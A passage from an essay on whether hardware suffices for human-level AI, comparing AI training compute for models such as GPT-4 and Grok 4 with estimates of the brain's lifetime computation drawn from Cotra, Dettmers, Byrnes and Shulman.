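In his essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), Dettmers counts a system as AGI only if it can also do physical work, a stricter standard than doing the cognitive tasks that people do. He also argues that hardware has almost finished improving. Shrinking transistors improves the efficiency of arithmetic much faster than that of moving data, and he thinks performance per dollar has risen since about 2018 only through one-time improvements, such as narrower number formats. He expected scaling to remain useful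 for one or two more years.

Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises a reply by Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on low-level GPU software. Fu thinks developers use current chips so poorly that designing hardware and software together could bring another tenfold improvement. His company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but measured utilisation supports part of it. Training Llama 3.1 used at most 43% of its chips' peak speed, so full use would only slightly more than double the training speed. The rest of a tenfold gain would have to come from elsewhere, such as narrower number formats or better use of chips when running finished models, which often wastes more of a chip's capacity than training does.

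Dettmers is right that several recent gains can't be repeated, but buyers still got nearly twice as much performance per dollar when they moved from the H100 to Blackwell. More importantly, an end to hardware progress wouldn't show that existing machines are too small for human-level AI, though it would limit how much larger training runs could get. Byrnes noted in 2023 that anyone could rent eight A100s for less than $10 an hour. If his estimate of the brain's computation is even roughly right, those eight chips could already run a program as capable as a first-rate scientist, if someone wrote it.

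### Training compared with a lifetime

Cotra's lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain does in its first 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years), which is 10²⁴ FLOP at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 (20 times as much) and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 (500 times as much). Neither model could do everything that an educated adult can.

The obvious explanation is that current methods learn inefficiently and developers make up for it with more computation. But how inefficient they are depends on the estimate of the brain:

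| FLOP/s for the brain | FLOP in 10⁹ seconds | GPT-4's training, in lifetimes | Grok 4's training, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 0.2 | 5 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

If the brain does very little computation, as Byrnes thinks, then there is a vastly better way to learn that nobody has found. If it needs 10²¹ FLOP/s, as Dettmers estimates, then language models have acquired a large part of what people know with less than a thousandth of the computation a brain performs in a lifetime. This makes it difficult to defend his 2015 view that it is naive to expect general intelligence from much less computation than the brain uses.

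A lifetime may also be the wrong comparison. Evolution has shaped the brains children are born with, and some people think this amounts to training over millions of earlier lives. If so, the 10²⁴ figure leaves out most of the computation. Byrnes thinks evolution mostly supplied a learning method and a rough design, which a small team of programmers could work out by trial and error. The model also learns more facts and languages than any person could, and its developers can train it once and then run as many copies as they have chips for.

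Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, offers another explanation for the gap. Chinchilla scaling implies roughly 20 tokens of training text for each parameter. If a brain has 10¹⁴ adjustable synapses and takes in the equivalent of ten tokens per second, it would need about six million years to receive 20 tokens per synapse. People live far shorter lives, so evolution gave them large brains that learn from relatively little data. Developers do the opposite, training smaller networks for longer because those cost less to run. On this account, some of the extra training is a sensible way to save money rather than a sign of bad methods. Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the difference, partly because the cortex may not follow the same scaling rule as a Transformer.

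There is good evidence that better methods can bring the computation needed for training below what a brain performs in a lifetime. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or a third of a lifetime at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and OpenAI later used a similar amount to train gpt-oss-20b, a far more capable model. If the computation needed to match a given model falls threefold each year, reproducing Grok 4 will take one lifetime's computation within six years of its release, or within three years if the yearly fall is tenfold. But part of such a fall may come from distillation, in which case the smaller figure omits the computation used to train the larger model.

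The hardware could therefore have been sufficient for some better method, even though the methods people had needed hundreds of lifetimes of computation. The first claim is much harder to test, because nobody has found such a method. A thousand H100s at peak speed could do 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two weeks, which many organisations can afford. If one of them used that budget to train a system from scratch, without help from larger models, and the system could learn an unfamiliar profession about as well as a person, the claim would be true. Until then, the human brain is the only thing known to learn so much with so little computation, and the estimate of how much it uses is uncertain by a factor of at least ten thousand.
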